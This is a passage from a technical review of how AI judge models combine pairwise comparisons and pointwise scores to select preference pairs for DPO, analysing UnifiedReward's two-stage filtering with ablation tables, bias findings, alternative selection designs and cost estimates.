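A judge may still reach a different conclusion when it sees two outputs together, because each affects what stands out in the other. This happens to people too. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but those who scored the answers separately marked the dense one down heavily for being dense and not following the instructions.

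In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this contrast effect on pairs that should tie. They wrote prompts with three formatting instructions that software could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 produced answers that followed all three, then rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering while still following the instructions. Four open models judged only how well each answer followed the instructions. Depending on the judge, the original and the rewrite received identical scores in 85 to 93 per cent of pairs, but comparisons ended in a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent.

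Most of these pairs would be conflicts by the *TrustJudge* definition, but here the scores were right and the comparisons were wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute the same pattern, equal scores but a clear winner in the comparison, to a real difference that the scores were too coarse to show. Either explanation can be true of a given pair, and the conflict rate alone doesn't show which one is.

The result also shows a risk in removing ties. Tripathi and colleagues combined each judge's probabilities from both answer orders, much as Wang and colleagues recommend, and the judges still picked winners between equally good answers. In a preference dataset, those winners would look the same as answers that were actually better.

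### Pairs that are nearly equal

All these causes have more effect when two outputs are close in quality, because a small bias is enough to change the verdict. Chance also has more effect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two outputs differ in quality by 0.1, the better one wins 52 per cent of comparisons, and two independent verdicts disagree half the time. If they differ by 3, the better one wins 95 per cent, and two independent verdicts disagree 9 per cent of the time.

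Brocai and Becker found this pattern in two collections with human ratings, one of school reading passages that teachers had compared for difficulty and one of student essays graded from 1 to 6. They took 200 texts from each and had models compare pairs in both orders. Excluding the weakest judge, Gemma-3-4B, the models gave the same verdict both times for 57 to 78 per cent of the closest quarter of pairs and 84 to 97 per cent of the quarter furthest apart.

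They then used each judge's comparisons to rank the texts and checked the results against human rankings. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in only 22 per cent of the reading-passage pairs, against 78 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. GPT-5.4-mini was about as consistent as GPT-5.4-nano, at 80 per cent, but its ranking correlated better with the teachers', at 0.83.

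A judge's consistency on close pairs is weakly related to its ranking accuracy because a wrong verdict there only swaps near neighbours, and errors in both directions average out over many comparisons. Errors on distant pairs lower accuracy more. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts 60 per cent of the time, and the rankings got worse as the errors moved to more distant pairs. Across their 12 combinations of judge and collection, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and only 0.25 with consistency on close ones. With so few data points, and both collections from education, they could have missed a moderate effect for close pairs.

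In two-stage filtering, each candidate has only one comparison, so errors can't average out. A comparison that contradicts the scores is more informative when the scores are far apart. If the top-scoring image loses to one with a much lower score, chance is a less likely explanation, and either the score or the comparison is probably seriously wrong.

### Which verdict is more accurate?

In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues tried to mislead judges with style. The judges first compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, including any errors. The judges switched their preference to the rewritten answer in about 35 per cent of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only 9 per cent when they scored them separately.

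The rewriting might have made some answers better, and MT-Bench has no answer key to check this against. Separate scores might also change less only because they are less sensitive. The prompts with formatting instructions help address both objections, because software can check which answer is better. Without changes in style, both methods could identify the answer that followed the instructions. When the answer that broke one or two instructions sounded more assertive, the comparisons became much less accurate, while the scores stayed about as accurate as before.

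Comparisons did better than scores in a test on images. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models to judge vehicles in generated driving videos. Both used the same frozen vision model, but one compared two images and the other scored them separately. The comparison model was right on 95 per cent of test pairs and the scoring model on 91 per cent.

To make the pairs, Zhang and colleagues generated the same scene several times, giving the video model less guidance each time so that the vehicles came out worse. Both images in a pair showed the same vehicle at the same moment, which limited irrelevant differences. They also blurred some of the better images and sharpened some of the worse ones so that the judging models couldn't rely on sharpness alone. The comparison model had no position bias because its formula combines both orders and gives the opposite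 result when the images are swapped.

The scoring model gave scores from 0 to 1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula it could never assign a preference a probability above 73 per cent. This limit may have hurt training, even though accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), human annotators judging the look of images were also closer to the group's consensus when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. One reason is that people use scales differently. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Comparisons remove that difference, but a single judge model has less to gain from them because it scores every candidate itself.

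In these results, comparisons work better when candidates differ mainly in visible quality, and scores work better when they differ in tone or length. The outputs of UnifiedReward's image and video generators are more like the candidates in the driving test, while those of its two generators that write answers are more like the candidates in the tests by Tripathi and colleagues. The same two-stage rule could therefore remove flawed images from one dataset and good but plainly written answers from another.

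## Does the two-stage method give better results than either stage alone?

The most direct evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. The UnifiedReward paper trained the image generator SDXL with DPO on preference pairs selected in four ways: at random, from scores only, from comparisons only, and with both stages. Three reward models, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, then rated the resulting images by predicting how much people would like each one for its caption. Higher numbers are better.

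| Selection of pairs | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 57.82 | 32.61 | 0.84 |
| Random | 58.32 | 31.49 | 0.75 |
| Scores only | 60.89 | 32.56 | 0.94 |
| Comparisons only | 62.94 | 33.14 | 1.01 |
| Both stages | 68.28 | 34.46 | 1.09 |

Two-stage filtering scored highest on all three scorers, and filtering by comparisons alone came second. The two-stage method beat comparisons alone by 5.34 on PickScore, 1.32 on HPSv2 and 0.08 on ImageReward. Training on pairs selected by scores alone left the HPSv2 score almost unchanged.

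Training on random pairs lowered HPSv2 by 1.12 and ImageReward by 0.09, even though the pairs' labels carry no information about quality. DPO on arbitrary pairs may damage the generator slightly, or the drop may be chance. The ablation has no error bars, so we can't tell which. If the drop was chance, the 0.08 lead on ImageReward and the 0.58 gap on HPSv2 between the two single stages could be chance too. The PickScore result seems less likely to be chance, since random pairs changed that score by only 0.50. Agreement among the scorers does little to rule out chance, because one lucky training run would raise all three scores.

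The first version of the UnifiedReward paper, from March 2025, doesn't compare the two-stage method with either stage alone. Its only DPO experiment on image generation used SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL, and compared two-stage pairs with Pick-a-Pic's human preferences. PickScore rose from 43.24 to 63.32 with the two-stage pairs and to 54.32 with the human ones, even though there were only 14,000 two-stage pairs and Pick-a-Pic has about 851,000. But Pick-a-Pic's images came from other generators, so the datasets differ in the origin of their images as well as in their labels. The experiment is good evidence that the pipeline as a whole works, but it doesn't test whether both stages are needed.

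### Do the stages complement each other?

The developers explain the ablation result by saying that comparisons and scores are complementary. Comparisons change the final pair only when they contradict the scores or break ties, so they must do this often for the explanation to hold. The large gap between scores only and both stages therefore implies frequent conflicts, many ties, or a scores-only variant that didn't take the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates.

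A rough calculation, which is not a published result, shows how frequent the conflicts would have to be. Taking random selection as the zero point, scores only raised PickScore by 2.57 and both stages raised it by 9.96. Suppose that scores only did take the extremes, and that every pair the comparisons replaced had been in the wrong order and had cancelled one correct pair. If a share f of the pairs was wrong, the gain shrinks to 1 − 2f of its full size:

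1 − 2f = 2.57 / 9.96, so f ≈ 0.37

The comparisons would then have corrected the pair for 37 per cent of prompts. The same calculation gives 32 per cent for HPSv2 and 22 per cent for ImageReward. If the replaced pairs were useless rather than backwards, the shares would rise to 74, 64 and 44 per cent.

If conflicts are independent, about 22 per cent of comparisons must conflict for the pair to change for 37 per cent of prompts, and about 12 per cent for it to change for 22 per cent. A judge of this size could plausibly contradict itself that often. The calculation is generous, though, because it assumes that every change was an improvement. On GenAI-Bench, a public test of judges, UnifiedReward disagreed with people on 29 per cent of the image pairs where people had a preference. If it is wrong close to that often when comparing SDXL images, many of the changes would have thrown out a good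 image. But DPO can give more weight to a pair labelled the wrong way round than to a correct one, so fewer corrections might be enough.

Ties are also likely. In *Pref-GRPO*, a later paper from the UnifiedReward group, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that UnifiedReward gives "highly compressed" scores to similar images from the same prompt. On a scale of 1 to 5, scores that close together will often be equal.

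But ties don't explain the whole table. If nearly all ten images tied, scores would add little in the second stage, yet in the ablation, adding scores to comparisons more than doubled the PickScore gain over random selection. If only some images tied, scores alone should do well. For example, if the best three of ten images tie at the top and the worst three tie at the bottom, choosing one at random from each group still gives a pair in the right order. The two images are on average seven places apart in the true ranking, compared with only 3.7 for two images paired at random for a comparison.

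The next table compares that expectation with the gains over random selection. The second column assumes that the judge never makes mistakes or declares ties, and that "comparisons only" meant using one of the compared pairs.

| Rule | Average gap in rank | PickScore gain | HPSv2 gain | ImageReward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 3.7 | 4.62 | 1.65 | 0.26 |
| Scores only, taking the extremes | 9 | 2.57 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
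| Both stages | 9 | 9.96 | 2.97 | 0.34 |

With such a judge, selecting by score alone would match the two-stage method and easily beat using pairwise comparisons alone. In the ablation, score-only selection came last of the three. This could happen if badly overrated images often received top scores and pairwise comparisons usually filtered them out, which would make the two stages complementary in the developers' sense.

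A less interesting explanation fits the results at least as well: the scores-only variant may have drawn two candidates at random and used the scores only to decide which was better. Its average gap would then also be 3.7 places, so it would do about as well as comparisons only, or slightly worse because of ties, and using both stages would beat it by a wide margin. Most of the two-stage advantage would come from taking the extremes of ten candidates, which is possible with scores alone. In that case, the ablation wouldn't have tested two-stage filtering against the serious alternative that needs the least compute, pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest.

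The two-stage method's lead over comparisons alone also has a simple explanation. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* found that the pairs with the largest margin trained image generators best, and it gives an example with four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. Any split into two pairs puts the good image in one pair and two images of almost the same quality in the other. Picking a compared pair at random would give a nearly meaningless label half the time. Using the scores to pick the best and worst images avoids this, so the two stages together should beat comparisons alone even if the judge never contradicts itself.

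### What the released material can settle

The results table alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Counting the ties and conflicts among the SDXL candidates would distinguish them, but that requires the candidates and all the judge's verdicts on them. The developers' Hugging Face page, *UnifiedReward Training Data* (CodeGoat24, 2025), lists ten datasets for training judges, but not the SDXL preference pairs.

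According to *Unified-Reward-7B*, code for both pairwise comparison and scoring is public. Another group could therefore generate ten SDXL images for each of a few hundred captions, have the judge compare and score them, and count how often the comparisons change the final pair. If the pair changed for only 5 per cent of prompts, conflicts and ties could hardly account for a gap this large, and a different scores-only rule would be the most likely explanation. Code that only runs the judge can't show which rule the developers used, because they selected the pairs after the judge had answered.

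### Automatic scorers as the measure

All the figures in the ablation come from reward models, with no human ratings. The three models used to check UnifiedReward's work were slightly less accurate than UnifiedReward itself at predicting human preferences on GenAI-Bench. Excluding ties, PickScore matched human preferences on 67.2 per cent of image pairs, HPSv2 on 68.4 per cent and ImageReward on 65.0 per cent, compared with 70.9 per cent for UnifiedReward.

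Random errors matter less than those percentages suggest. In the first version's experiment, the developers generated images for 4,832 captions, and over that many images a scorer that is right two times in three can still detect a modest average improvement. Systematic errors, however, don't average out. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors by showing reward models one image with a correct and an incorrect description. Because the image was the same, a scorer couldn't succeed by preferring the prettier picture.

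The three scorers did well when the wrong description mentioned an extra object or attribute, with accuracies from 82 to 96 per cent. On WhatsUp, which tests object positions, their accuracy was about chance (50 to 52 per cent). They did little better on Winoground, where the two descriptions put the same things in different arrangements (54 to 57 per cent), or on one of the two counting tests (53 to 56 per cent). If two-stage filtering made SDXL better or worse at placing and counting objects, their scores might not show it. Su and colleagues found that general training in vision doesn't guarantee a good scorer. HPSv3, a newer model, started from a vision-language model that got 83.4 per cent on Winoground, but accuracy fell to 66.9 per cent after training on human preferences.

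Scores can also rise while the images get visibly worse. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev by reinforcement learning, with UnifiedReward's scores as the reward. The images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style, yet PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.88 and ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.38, though neither was used in training. DPO on a fixed set of pairs exploits a judge's weaknesses less than reinforcement learning does, so the SDXL models may not have the same fault, but higher scores don't rule it out.

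The ablation's PickScores range from 58 to 68, while PickScores are normally in the low twenties, so they must have been converted to a different scale. The lead of 5.34 therefore can't be compared with PickScores from other papers, and it doesn't indicate how noticeable the improvement would be to a viewer.

### How much depends on the judge

UnifiedReward was trained on several judging tasks together, and its developers compared it with a version trained only on judgments of generated images. The table shows the accuracy of both models on GenAI-Bench's images, and of LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the model both started from.

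| Judge | Accuracy without tied pairs | Accuracy with tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 53.2% | 39.7% |
| Image-only version | 64.0% | 39.4% |
| UnifiedReward | 70.9% | 54.8% |

Image-only training improved the judge's accuracy at picking the better of two unequal images, but left its accuracy with ties included unchanged. Training on the other tasks as well improved both. Recognising ties matters for two-stage filtering because a judge that picks a winner between equal images sorts them arbitrarily into chosen and rejected lists.

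UnifiedReward's developers compared it with GPT-4o on judging answers about images, not generated images. On VLRewardBench, GPT-4o was right 65.8 per cent of the time and UnifiedReward 66.1 per cent. UnifiedReward was better at spotting answers that describe things not in the picture (78.4 against 67.6 per cent), and GPT-4o was better at judging reasoning (70.5 against 60.5). Using one instead of the other to build a dataset could therefore change which flaws the generator learns to avoid, even with the same selection rule.

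### Results on video and on questions about images

The first version of the paper also reports DPO results for the three other generators. The table gives each generator's score before DPO, after DPO on existing preference data, and after DPO on two-stage pairs. The existing data is LLaVA-Houd-DPO for questions about videos, LLaVA-Critic's pairs for questions about images, and VideoDPO for video generation.

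| Test | Before | Existing data | Two-stage pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSRVTT (open video questions) | 52.8 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| MSVD (open video questions) | 69.7 | 72.8 | 78.3 |
| TGIF (open video questions) | 51.9 | 54.9 | 59.7 |
| LongVideoBench (multiple choice) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| MLVU (multiple choice) | 70.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Video-MME (multiple choice) | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| LLaVABench (image questions) | 90.3 | 100.3 | 101.4 |
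| WildVision (image questions) | 54.9 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| VBench total (video generation) | 80.95 | 81.80 | 82.10 |

Accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points on open-ended questions about videos, which GPT-3.5-Turbo graded by checking whether each answer matched a reference answer. On the three multiple-choice tests, the gains were only 0.2 to 1.4 points, and another method, TPO, scored slightly higher on two of them. The developers point out that their preference data had no multiple-choice questions, and they count it as a success that training did no harm on these tests. It is also possible that the model learned to phrase its answers to suit the grader rather than to understand videos better. The small multiple-choice gains fit this explanation, since phrasing matters little on those tests, but the lack of multiple-choice questions in the preference data could explain them too.

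Video generation improved modestly, with the VBench total rising by 1.15 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the quality score, which rose from 82.71 to 84.11. The score for matching the caption rose from 73.93 to 74.06.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the two stages, because each compares one whole pipeline with another. For questions about videos, the existing and new pairs take their questions from the same source, but the answers, the judge and the selection rule all differ. The judge had also trained on 16,000 of the source's 17,000 labelled examples. The developers drew their 14,000 questions from the same 17,000, so the judge had already trained on at least 13,000 of them with preferences attached, an advantage it wouldn't have on new material.

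The comparison with LLaVA-Critic is better controlled, since both pipelines started from the same image questions and trained the same generator with the same settings. The results are also much closer. LLaVA-Critic's pairs raised the LLaVABench score by 10.0 points, and the two-stage pairs raised it by 1.1 points more. The largest difference on any of the five tests was 3.4 points, on LLaVABench-Wilder. The judge again changed along with the selection method, so it is unclear how much of this small lead came from the second stage.

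### Evidence from other experiments

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the ablation, on SDXL or any other generator. Several experiments test scores against pairwise comparisons, but none tests the two combined.

*Pref-GRPO* comes closest, although the same group wrote it. It modifies GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of images for each prompt. GRPO rewards each image with its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the scores. When the scores are nearly equal, dividing by the tiny spread turns trivial differences into large rewards. Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with win rates, so an image that beat six of the seven others got 6/7. On their own test of how well images match their prompts, FLUX.1-dev went from 61.30 to 63.62 when trained with UnifiedReward's scores and to 69.46 when trained with win rates,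 and training with win rates didn't turn its images dark.

Part of that gain may come from a better judge, since the comparisons used UnifiedReward-Think, a successor to the model that gave the scores. The procedure also compares every image with every other, so one bad verdict changes a win rate by only a seventh, whereas in two-stage filtering it can remove the best candidate.

*GenArena* (2026) also got better results from pairwise comparisons than from scores, in this case when ranking whole image-editing models. It ranked the models once by their average scores and once by Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a single number, as in chess. The Elo ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with a public ranking based on people's votes, compared with 0.36 for the score ranking. However, each model's rating combines many comparisons, so individual errors average out here too.

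*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) found an advantage for scores at a different stage of the process, training an image generator. It describes two reward models built from the same vision-language model, one trained on people's comparisons and the other on people's scores. Both scored one image at a time during the generator's training. The model trained on scores led to better-looking images with fewer artifacts, which the report attributes to the extra information in a score about how good an image is. This supports half of the complementarity argument, that scores contain something comparisons lack. It leaves open whether a judge that can already compare and score gives better results when asked to do both.

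## What other ways are there to combine comparisons with scores?

UnifiedReward compares candidates first and then scores them, which takes 15 judgments for ten candidates. With the same judge, a developer could compare more pairs, compare only after scoring, or compare only the two outputs about to enter the dataset. No published experiment seems to test these designs against two-stage filtering on the same candidates, so the support for each comes mostly from arithmetic and from systems built for related purposes.

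### Comparing every pair

For ten candidates, the judge compares all 45 pairs but gives no pointwise scores. The developer fits a Bradley-Terry score to each candidate from these comparisons, then uses the highest-scoring candidate as the chosen output and the lowest-scoring as the rejected output. If the judge compares each pair once and declares no ties, the fitted scores rank the candidates by number of wins, so the developer can select both outputs just by counting wins.

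One wrong verdict takes away only one of a candidate's nine possible wins. The method's weaknesses are the number of judgments, which rises to 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the difficulty of estimating the margin. If a candidate wins all nine comparisons, raising its score always makes those results more probable, so no finite score fits best. Software can add a penalty that keeps the scores finite, but the margin then depends partly on the penalty.

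A developer can save money by having the judge compare only a random subset of the pairs, and can still check for cycles. Pokharel and colleagues do this by checking only complete groups, meaning groups of three candidates in which the judge has compared all three pairs. Ten candidates form 120 groups of three and can contain at most 40 cycles, so the estimated coefficient of consistency is 1 minus three times the share of complete groups that are cyclic. If the judge compares each pair with a probability of one half, about 15 groups will be complete. One cycle among them gives a coefficient of 0.8, while a judge choosing at random would average 0.25. Fifteen groups are too few to assess one prompt, but a developer could pool them over thousands of prompts.

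### Knockout tournaments

One knockout tournament can find the best candidate and another can find the worst. The judge first compares the ten candidates in five pairs, as UnifiedReward does. It then compares the five winners with each other, eliminating the loser each time, until one is left, which takes four more comparisons. It does the same with the five losers but eliminates the winner each time, which takes another four, for a total of 13. Two full tournaments would take 18, but the second needs only the losers because the worst candidate always loses its first comparison if the judge is consistent.

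The tournament therefore differs from UnifiedReward in using eight further comparisons instead of the ten scores. This makes the result more sensitive to the judge's errors. The best candidate may have to win four comparisons in a row, whereas under UnifiedReward's rule it has to win one. If the judge is right 90 per cent of the time, the candidate has only a 66 per cent chance of winning all four. The tournament also provides no margin, so a developer can't use it to discard prompts whose candidates are all about equally good.

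### Scoring first

Another option is for the judge to score all ten candidates, then compare the top three with each other and the bottom three with each other. This adds six comparisons to the ten scores, for a total of 16 judgments. The chosen output is the one with the most wins in the top group, and the rejected output is the one with the fewest wins in the bottom group. If each candidate in a group wins once, the scores can break the tie. An overrated candidate can lose first place, but only to another candidate in the top three, and a good candidate with a low score is never compared with them. On a five-point scale, tied scores may also make the choice of candidates for each group arbitrary.

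The smallest addition is a final check. The judge scores all ten candidates, then compares the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one in both orders. The developer keeps the pair only if the higher-scoring candidate wins both times. This takes 12 judgments and tests the preference that DPO will learn, which UnifiedReward's procedure usually doesn't do. However, the check can only reject a pair, not find a better one. An overrated image will usually pass because it only has to beat the lowest-scoring candidate.

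### One contradictory verdict

The six bicycle images from the earlier example show how the designs differ. Their scores are A 90, C 75, E 70, B 60, D 40 and F 30. Assume that the higher-scoring image wins every comparison except one, in which B beats A.

With a shortlist of three at each end, the judge compares A with C and E. A wins both. At the other end, F loses to B and D, so the final pair is A over F. The judge never compares A with B, so the contradiction isn't detected.

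The result of a knockout tournament depends on the draw. If A is compared with B first, A is eliminated, C wins the tournament, and the final pair is C over F. Suppose instead that the first round compares A with D, B with F, and C with E, and that B then advances through the next round without a comparison. A beats C, then loses to B in the final. B is now the chosen output, although C and E would both have beaten it.

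| Design | Judgments for six images | Final pair |
|---|---|---|
| Final check | 8 | A over F |
| Shortlist of three at each end | 12 | A over F |
| Knockout tournaments | 7 | A, B, C or E over F, depending on the draw |
| UnifiedReward's rule | 9 | C over F if A meets B, otherwise A over F |
| All pairs | 15 | A or C over F, with four wins each |

Over all draws, A wins the tournament 53 per cent of the time, C or E 33 per cent and B 13 per cent. UnifiedReward's rule excludes A only if B is its single opponent, which happens in one draw out of five. The judge's preference for B over A therefore removes A more than twice as often in a knockout, which helps if A really has a third wheel but hurts if the judge was wrong about B.

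### Win rates in place of scores

*Pref-GRPO* uses the all-pairs design during reinforcement learning, rewarding each image with its win rate. It doesn't build a preference dataset, but its experiments help show what comparisons add to scores. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop GRPO from exaggerating small score differences. GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the spread of the scores, and the result, called the advantage, controls how strongly training favours an image. Four images that score 3.50, 3.51, 3.52 and 3.53 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as four images that score 1, 2, 3 and 4.

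Win rates alone don't solve this. Those four images would have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and since GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too, the advantages don't change. Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, one image with a score far above the rest can get an advantage of up to 2.65. If all eight win rates are different, the highest advantage is 1.53. An image that the scorer badly overrates therefore has less influence on training. This explanation follows from the formulas. Wang and colleagues give a different one, that win rates spread the images further apart.

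As a control, they also calculated win rates from UnifiedReward's scores by counting how many images in the group had a lower score, which required no comparisons. Training on these win rates greatly reduced the drift toward dark images. But on their own test of prompt-following, it scored only 0.7 points higher than training on the scores themselves, while training on win rates from real comparisons scored 5.8 points higher. So about 5.1 points came from the new verdicts, and part of that may be due to the newer judge that gave them.

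With 16 images per group, comparing all pairs required 480 judgments per training step instead of 64 scores, 7.5 times as many. The time rose only 4.4 times, from 5 to 22 seconds, because the server handled many requests at once.

When Wang and colleagues reversed a random tenth of the verdicts, the test result fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result from training on scores. Each image's win rate averages seven verdicts, so independent errors partly cancel. A judge's real errors may not be independent. For example, a preference for dark images would affect many verdicts in the same direction.

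In another experiment they added a pointwise score to the win rate. The score came from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. This brought training closer to what CLIP measures, and prompt-following rose slightly, from 69.46 to 70.02, but all four measures of image quality fell a little.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, also use win rates, but they calculate all of them from scores. Their method, Calibrated Preference Optimization or CaPO, generates 16 images per prompt and scores each one with a reward model. It then puts the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the probability that each image would beat each of the others, and averages those probabilities:

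calibrated score of i = average over all other images j of sigmoid(r(i) − r(j))

At N = 10, CaPO scores each of the ten images and calculates the 45 pairwise comparisons from those scores, without a judge comparing the images directly. The resulting win rates follow the same order as the scores, so with one reward model the best and worst images are the same as when ranking by score alone. Errors in the scores also carry over to the win rates.

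CaPO trains the generator to match the size of the gap between calibrated scores, which DPO ignores. CaPO's loss is the squared difference between that gap and β times the gap in implicit rewards. If three images score 2, 1 and 0, the best and worst have calibrated scores of 0.81 and 0.19, and the target gap is 0.61. If they score 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the target is only 0.07. Images with nearly equal scores therefore have little effect on training, a safeguard that DPO and two-stage filtering lack.

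Lee and colleagues trained SDXL with CaPO and, separately, with DPO, using the images rated best and worst by VILA, a model that scores visual appeal. The trained generator's image had a higher VILA score than the original's in 83.1 per cent of cases after CaPO and 81.8 per cent after DPO. It had a higher VQAscore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, in 49.6 per cent of cases after CaPO and 46.4 per cent after DPO. So CaPO gained slightly more on the target measure and lost less on the other.

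Besides using a calibrated target, CaPO gives different weights to different noise levels during training. In an experiment with three reward models, removing that weighting cut the win rate on VILA from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent, below the 78.6 per cent that DPO reached with the same rule for selecting pairs.

That rule handles reward models that disagree. It draws the chosen output from the images that no other image matches or beats on every score, and the rejected output from the corresponding group at the bottom. These groups are called Pareto fronts. With CaPO's loss, picking pairs this way gave a win rate of 79.2 per cent on VILA, against 75.0 per cent for adding up the scores. Both methods gave 61.2 per cent on MPS, a model of general preference. The models that selected the pairs were also used to evaluate the results, so these gains may partly reflect the models' biases. A developer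 could apply the same rule to one judge's scores and its win rates from real comparisons, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that.

### A common reference point

In *Think Socially via Cognitive Reasoning*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) score the candidates first and then compare them with one from the same pool. They collect ten responses to a question about a social situation, such as what a team member will probably do next. The language model DeepSeek-R1 writes criteria for that situation and uses them to score each response. The response in the middle of the resulting ranking becomes the anchor, and R1 reranks the whole pool against it. If R1 compared the anchor with each of the other nine responses separately, the process would take 19 judgments, made up of ten scores and nine comparisons.

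An anchor gives all the comparisons a shared standard, which UnifiedReward's separate pairs don't have. But if the two best responses both beat the anchor, or the two worst both lose to it, those verdicts don't show which of the two is better unless R1 also reports by how much.

To test the ranking, six experts compared four models' responses to 500 situations. R1's order matched the experts' majority verdict in 57.6 per cent of pairs without reranking and 63.7 per cent with it. For a smaller judge, Qwen-3-32B, the figures were 56.7 and 62.2 per cent. This is direct evidence that comparing responses after scoring them can improve on the scores, at least for questions with no definite answer. But reranking also means the judge evaluates every response a second time, and simply scoring every response twice might also have raised agreement. On the situations that the experts labelled hard, reranking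 raised agreement from 47 to 62 per cent with R1 but lowered it from 65 to 59 per cent with Qwen.

Zhou and colleagues used the ranking to choose examples for ordinary fine-tuning, rather than to make pairs for DPO. Reranking required too much computation to repeat during reinforcement learning, so they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 26,676 pairs from the pipeline. Its choices matched the experts' 58.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than R1's did without reranking.

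*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines scoring and ranking in one request. The judge reads a principle, such as "be concise", and a group of responses, then scores each response and ranks them all. Ten candidates therefore take one judgment, although a much longer one. During training, part of the judge's reward depends on whether its scores agree with its ranking. A larger part depends on accuracy, with a bigger penalty for swapping two responses of very different quality than for swapping two of similar quality.

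Training a judge to be consistent removes contradictions from its output, but the consistent verdict may still be wrong. The training could also hide the conflicts that two-stage filtering relies on. Long lists are risky too, because language models are sensitive to a list's order and length. This is one reason Pokharel and colleagues recommend pairwise comparisons for large groups.

### Comparisons that improve the scorer

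Comparisons aren't needed for every prompt. *MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses them on a sample to build a better scoring method, which is then used without further comparisons. The method selects training examples for coding agents, which are language models that fix software by running commands and editing files. Each example is a trajectory, the record of one attempt.

The scoring method, or filter, consists of fixed rules, a rubric that a language model applies, and a formula for combining the results. The search for a good filter repeats three steps:

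1. A strong model reads pairs of trajectories that the current filter puts in the wrong order, with the judge's reasons, and proposes revised filters.
2. Each revised filter scores a sample of trajectories.
3. The best revision replaces the current filter if it agrees with the judge on clearly more pairs from a fixed test set.

For the main test set, a cheaper model compared 6,673 pairs in both orders. Kim and colleagues kept the 5,674 pairs for which it picked the same winner both times and discarded the other 15 per cent. During the search, agreement between the filter and the judge rose from 84.5 per cent after three rounds to 91.2 per cent at the end, and from 83.0 to 89.6 per cent on a separate set of trajectories.

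The final filter chose 1,000 of 4,286 trajectories. Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on them, solved 64.0 per cent of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 61.7 per cent after training on a random 1,000, and 63.1 per cent after training on all 4,286 or on 1,000 that passed a hand-written set of rules, so the filter's lead over the rules is small. On a second collection, the result was 56.5 per cent with the filter and 52.9 per cent with random selection. Each figure is the average of three evaluations of one trained model, so the figures don't show how much results would vary if the training were repeated.

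The savings are clearer. Each comparison by the cheaper model cost about $0.004, so comparing all 4,286 trajectories with each other would take 9.2 million comparisons and cost about $37,000. Scoring them would cost at most about $150, even with a separate request for each of nine rubric criteria.

Kim and colleagues treat every conflict between a comparison and a score as a mistake in the filter, which suits their purpose only if the comparisons are better than the scores. In pairs where one attempt had fixed the software and the other hadn't, the judge preferred the failed attempt 28.3 per cent of the time. They take this as evidence that a failed attempt can still be a useful example, but some of those preferences could be the judge's errors, which the filter would learn. The risk is greater for written answers, where Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive or flattering tone skewed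 comparisons more than scores. Adapting the method to preference pairs would be simple, since the filter could score ten candidates per prompt, but its effect on DPO is unknown.

### Price and closeness

In *MetaCurate*, a score from the cheaper model costs about the same as a comparison. At $0.004 each, the designs would cost this much for a dataset of 14,000 prompts:

| Design at N = 10 | Judgments per prompt | Cost for 14,000 prompts |
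|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 10 | $560 |
| Scores with a final check | 12 | $672 |
| Knockout tournaments | 13 | $728 |
| UnifiedReward's rule | 15 | $840 |
| Scores with a shortlist | 16 | $896 |
| All pairs | 45 | $2,520 |

The price is for long coding records, so short answers should cost less, but the ratios would be similar. With a cheap judge, the first five designs differ by only a few hundred dollars, so accuracy matters more than price. With a judge that costs $0.14 per request, as the stronger model in *MetaCurate* did for comparisons, comparing all pairs would cost about $88,000, and scoring with a final check would cost about $24,000. Generation time matters too. If a video takes a minute to generate, ten take ten minutes, and comparing all 45 pairs at one second each adds less than a minute.

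If the candidates differ widely, it makes sense to score them first and then check the final pair with a comparison. Judges are fairly consistent on distant pairs, so a failed check probably indicates a serious error. If only the top few candidates are close, more comparisons between them will hardly improve the dataset, because any of them makes a good contrast with the worst. Six comparisons on a shortlist are still worthwhile if the judge tends to score candidates with a particular flaw too highly, and the flaw, such as an extra wheel, is visible side by side.

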